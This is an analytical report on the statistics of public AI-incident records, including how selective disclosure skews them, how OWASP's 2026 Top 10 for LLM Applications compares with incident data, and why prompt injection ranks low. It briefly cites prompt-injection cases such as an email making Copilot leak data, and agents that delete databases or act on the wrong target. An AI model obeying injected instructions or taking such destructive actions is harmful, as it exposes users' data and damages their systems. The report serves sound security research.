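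A collection of incident records is less informative than its size suggests when many of the records share a source. A research team often tries the same idea on product after product, so we may learn little more from twenty of its findings than from five. Kumar and colleagues grouped their 336 main records by website to allow for this, and the range for realised harm became about as wide as 50 independent records would give. They warn that even this range may be too narrow, because one campaign or research programme can appear on several websites.

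Selective disclosure distorts the record most. Suppose that half of 1,000 incidents are data thefts through hostile emails and half are accidental deletions. Victims notice and report 2 per cent of the thefts but 20 per cent of the deletions, because a missing table is hard to overlook. The public record then contains 10 thefts and 100 deletions. Thefts make up 9 per cent of that record, with a Wilson interval of 5 to 16 per cent, although their true share is 50 per cent.

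A hundred times as many incidents would give 1,000 reported thefts and 10,000 reported deletions. Thefts would still make up 9 per cent of the record. The interval would shrink to between 8.6 and 9.6 per cent, but the estimate would be just as wrong. An analyst who knew both reporting rates could correct for them, but working out those rates requires data on the incidents nobody reported.

Older fields have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's collection of voluntary aviation safety reports, which carries a warning that it cannot show how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common. They also cite a public database of data breaches whose maintainers warn that disclosure laws skew its sources.

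### Testing an expert ranking against 6,639 records

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of security risks in software built on large language models. It is separate from the agentic list that Kumar and colleagues used. Two leaders of the project, Lambros and Wilson (2026), tested the experts' ranking against public records in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They call their work exploratory and say it is not an official OWASP release.

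Of the 6,639 labelled entries used, 6,297 came from three vulnerability databases (CVE, GHSA and OSV) and 342 came from AIAAIC. About 95 per cent are vulnerability records, which describe flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. OWASP (2026) nevertheless refers to "thousands of real-world AI security incidents" in its announcement of the new list.

Three language models sorted the entries into 20 candidate categories. The researchers then measured precision, the share of entries under a label that really belong there. It ranged from 93 per cent for prompt injection to 13 per cent for vector and embedding weaknesses, which concern the numerical indexes an assistant uses to find relevant documents. They also measured recall, the share of the entries belonging to a category that the models found. A simple correction uses both:

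corrected count = labelled entries × precision / recall

If the models put 100 entries in a category with a precision of 13 per cent, only 13 belong there. If those 13 are half of all the entries that belong there, a recall of 50 per cent, the corrected count is 26. Lambros and Wilson used a statistical model that allows for uncertainty in precision and recall and gives each category a range of possible ranks. At one point they write that low precision leads to large upward corrections, but it should lower a count, and only low recall should raise it.

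The correction is weakest for the AIAAIC entries, because nobody checked precision on them. For 16 of the 20 categories, nobody had directly measured recall on them either, so the model started from an assumed recall of about 1 per cent. At that rate, each correctly labelled entry represents about a hundred.

Lambros and Wilson found five large differences between the experts and the records. The table gives each middle rank with its 90 per cent range.

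| Category | Rank by expert vote | Rank from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Poisoning of an assistant's lasting memory | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploitation of MCP tool interfaces | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

Lambros and Wilson could compare the experts with the records on 17 categories. They found a kappa of 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, using a version of the measure that penalises large differences in rank more than small ones. They call the agreement weak, but the interval runs from slightly worse than chance to moderate agreement, so the test can't establish that the experts and the records agree or that they disagree.

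Perfect agreement would be surprising in any case, because the roughly 29 experts who voted scored how important each risk was. A rare attack that empties a company's database may matter more than a common one that produces a rude reply.

### How the vote and the records became one list

For the 2026 list, the vote counted for three quarters and the records for one quarter. Before combining them, Lambros and Wilson put both on a common scale, which shows how many standard deviations a category lies above or below the average:

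score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × records

Suppose prompt injection scores 1.6 on the vote and −0.2 on the records, while misinformation scores −0.4 on the vote and 1.6 on the records. If the vote has a weight of 0.75 and the records 0.25, prompt injection's combined score is 1.2 − 0.05 = 1.15 and misinformation's is −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1. Misinformation is far behind despite its much higher score on the records. With equal weights, they would nearly tie, at 0.7 and 0.6.

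The vote alone determined the rank of three categories, including data and model poisoning, because recall could not be estimated from the records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that, among the other categories, prompt injection stayed first, excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and misinformation rose from ninth to seventh.

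The weights were not calculated. Lambros and Wilson argue that the list is meant to express practitioners' consensus, and that the records are too noisy to overturn it. Giving most weight to the vote seems sensible with such poor data, but it means the finished list can't be evidence that incidents support the vote. Prompt injection would probably have stayed near the top whatever the records contained.

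Lambros and Wilson also conclude that the expert ranking is "robust" because four other classifiers did not change it. This is mistaken because the experts voted without using a classifier, so no classifier could have changed their votes. The test applied only to the ranking from the records, and even there it was narrow, since three of the four models have the same names as the three that originally labelled the entries.

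A further check compared the order of the categories with labels from a human reviewer and found a correlation of 0.918. This is encouraging, but one person reviewed all 1,200 entries in the check. Before seeing the models' answers, the reviewer disagreed with their consensus on about 75 per cent of the entries, or roughly 900. In the final labels, the reviewer disagreed on only 553, and so must have switched to the models' answer at least about 350 times after seeing it. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, but the final labels are not independent of the models. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that a second reviewer would help.

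In a smaller comparison, they labelled 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had collected, and reproduced 26 per cent of that group's labels. They call this corroboration, but it looks more like a sign that the categories are hard to apply.

### Why prompt injection ranked twelfth

Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend so actively against prompt injection that few successful attacks become public. The published list gives the same explanation in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

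Defences probably stop some attacks, but this is a poor explanation for a low rank in these records, because a vulnerability database lists flaws that people have found, not attacks that got past the defences. If companies and researchers work hardest on prompt injection, they should find and report more flaws of that kind. The explanation is also too flexible, because it could explain a low count for any risk that experts take seriously. Testing it would require the number of attacks that companies blocked, which public databases don't contain.

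The labels may explain part of the result. A hostile email that makes an assistant leak a customer list fits both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, but each entry gets only one label. Lambros and Wilson report that their original classifier put too many entries under sensitive information disclosure, which they tried to correct. The high precision for prompt injection means that most entries under that label belong there, but the models may still have missed others.

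Vulnerability databases are also better suited to defects that a programmer can locate and fix in a particular version of a program. Prompt injection exploits a general property of language models, so many products that are vulnerable to it may never get an entry.

Another possibility is that prompt injection rarely causes harm and the experts overrate it. Recent news or OWASP's earlier lists may have influenced them, as Lambros and Wilson admit. Wang and colleagues provide some support for the view that harm is rare. In their collection, prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild. Successful injections can be hard to notice, though, so the true number may be higher.

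The makeup of the databases and the overlapping labels seem the most likely reasons that prompt injection ranks twelfth, because both would lower its rank even if nobody defended against it. They don't show how often criminals use prompt injection.

Lambros and Wilson attribute the difference in MCP exploitation's ranking to its newness. This explanation is more convincing, because older entries cannot describe attacks on a standard that did not exist before November 2024. Counting only later entries would be an easy test. But the models may also have classified flaws in MCP servers as ordinary software vulnerabilities or supply-chain problems, which they can resemble. The difference may not be real, since the two ranges for MCP exploitation overlap from sixth to ninth place.

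The models classified 863 entries as the use of language models as weapons. Lambros and Wilson attribute the large number to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation. But AIAAIC, the obvious source of such cases, supplied only 342 entries in total, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from the vulnerability databases, where deepfakes should be rare. Many of those labels are probably wrong, or the category covers something quite different from what its name suggests.

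### Why two catalogues disagree about attackers

Wang and colleagues report that 62 of 72 incidents that caused harm in the wild (86 per cent) had no attacker. Kumar and colleagues give no matching figure for the generative systems in which the agent itself acted, but they break those records down by how each event became public and how autonomous the agent was. Adding up the failures that caused harm without an attacker gives 4 for assistants, 1 for agents that need approval, 16 for semi-autonomous agents and 13 for fully autonomous ones, for a total of 34 of 81, or 42 per cent.

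| | Wang and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without an attacker | 62 | 34 |
| Other harm | 10 | 47 |
| All incidents with harm | 72 | 81 |
| Share without an attacker | 86% | 42% |

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the Wilson intervals, about 76 to 92 per cent and 32 to 53 per cent, don't come close to overlapping. Mistakes about who was an attacker are also a poor explanation. Another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, and in 66 of them it agreed on whether there was an attacker. Even if all six disagreements were incidents wrongly labelled as having no attacker, the share would still be 78 per cent.

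The denominators are similar, since both leave out demonstrations that harmed nobody. The 72 in Wang and colleagues' collection are among the 199 incidents eligible for rebuilding. Dividing 62 by 199 would give 31 per cent, but would include demonstrations, vendor tests and reports of attack campaigns. The registry's 81 include 44 attacks in the wild and three cases of harm that became public through researchers.

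The gap in the share of accidents comes more from the attacks than from the accidents. If Wang and colleagues had recorded their 62 accidents alongside the registry's 47 other cases, their accident share would have fallen to 57 per cent. With the registry's 34 accidents and their own 10 other cases, it would have been 77 per cent.

Their inclusion rules explain at least some of the missing attacks. They exclude incidents in which an agent did what its malicious owner wanted, but the registry's rules seem to allow such incidents. They also count 10 attack campaigns from threat reports separately from harm in the wild. Adding those campaigns would lower the share to 62 of 82, or 76 per cent.

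Dates may matter too, since the registry starts in 2022 and Wang and colleagues start in January 2025. Of their eligible cases without an attacker, 13 are from 2025 and 77 are from 2026. How much each rule and date contributes is unclear without matching the two lists case by case.

The registry's own figure also depends on which systems are included. Adding physical systems such as robots raises the share of cases without an attacker from 34 of 81 to 77 of 124, or 62 per cent, because none of the 43 added cases had an attacker. In the full catalogue, which also includes cases where the agent did not act, the share is 87 of 184, or 47 per cent.

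The share of harm without an attacker is therefore 42, 47, 62 or 86 per cent, depending on which set of reports is counted. None of these figures is an estimate for all the assistants in use. But both catalogues show that such harm is a substantial part of what becomes public, which is a good reason to test for it.

### Existence, variety, ranking and frequency

One well-checked incident can show that a type of event exists. Selective reporting does little to weaken that claim, because it only leaves events out. The claim still has to match the evidence. EchoLeak shows that an email could make Copilot leak data, but it doesn't show that a criminal has stolen data that way. If a category is missing from a record, that shows very little, because a type that makes up 5 per cent of incidents has a good chance of being absent from a random sample of 20.

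A record can also set a lower bound on the number of incident types. The invented record contains at least 12, provided that the categories are really distinct. The Good-Turing and Chao1 estimates suggest that more types are probably missing, but they are too sensitive to copying and category rules to serve as forecasts. Searching a different kind of source is a better way to find missing types than collecting more reports from the same one.

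Ranking is harder because some types of incident are more likely than others to become public, so the order for all harm could differ from the order for known harm. An analyst can work out how large a difference in reporting would reverse the order. In the invented record, one category has three incidents and another has one, so a threefold difference would erase the lead, even ignoring chance. In Wang and colleagues' collection, acting on the wrong target caused 23 of the incidents with harm in the wild and prompt injection caused two. Reversing that order would require mistakes about targets to be almost twelve times as likely to become public. That is plausible because people notice a deleted database at once, while the victim of an attack like EchoLeak might see only a broken image.

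Kumar and colleagues show how easily such comparisons can change. In their main group of records, realised harm was far more common for fully autonomous agents than for assistants. They also reweighted the full catalogue so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of attacks, accidents, disclosures and demonstrations. The shares with realised harm were then 42 per cent for assistants, 41 per cent for agents that need approval, 34 per cent for semi-autonomous agents and 45 per cent for fully autonomous ones. They don't treat these as corrected figures, because some of the underlying groups contain only one or two records.

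Estimating how often incidents happen requires knowing how many assistants were in use, or how many tasks they carried out. Twenty incidents a year would be one for every 500 assistants if 10,000 were in use, but one for every 500,000 if 10 million were. Public records contain no such total, and Enkrypt AI warns users of the registry that its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

A fairly small random sample could support much more. Suppose investigators choose 500 shops at random from all those that use an assistant like Dana's, and examine their complete logs for the past year. If they find no data thefts, the Wilson interval puts the share of all such shops that had a theft that year at no more than about 0.8 per cent. This works only if the chosen shops agree to take part and their logs would reveal a theft that nobody had noticed.
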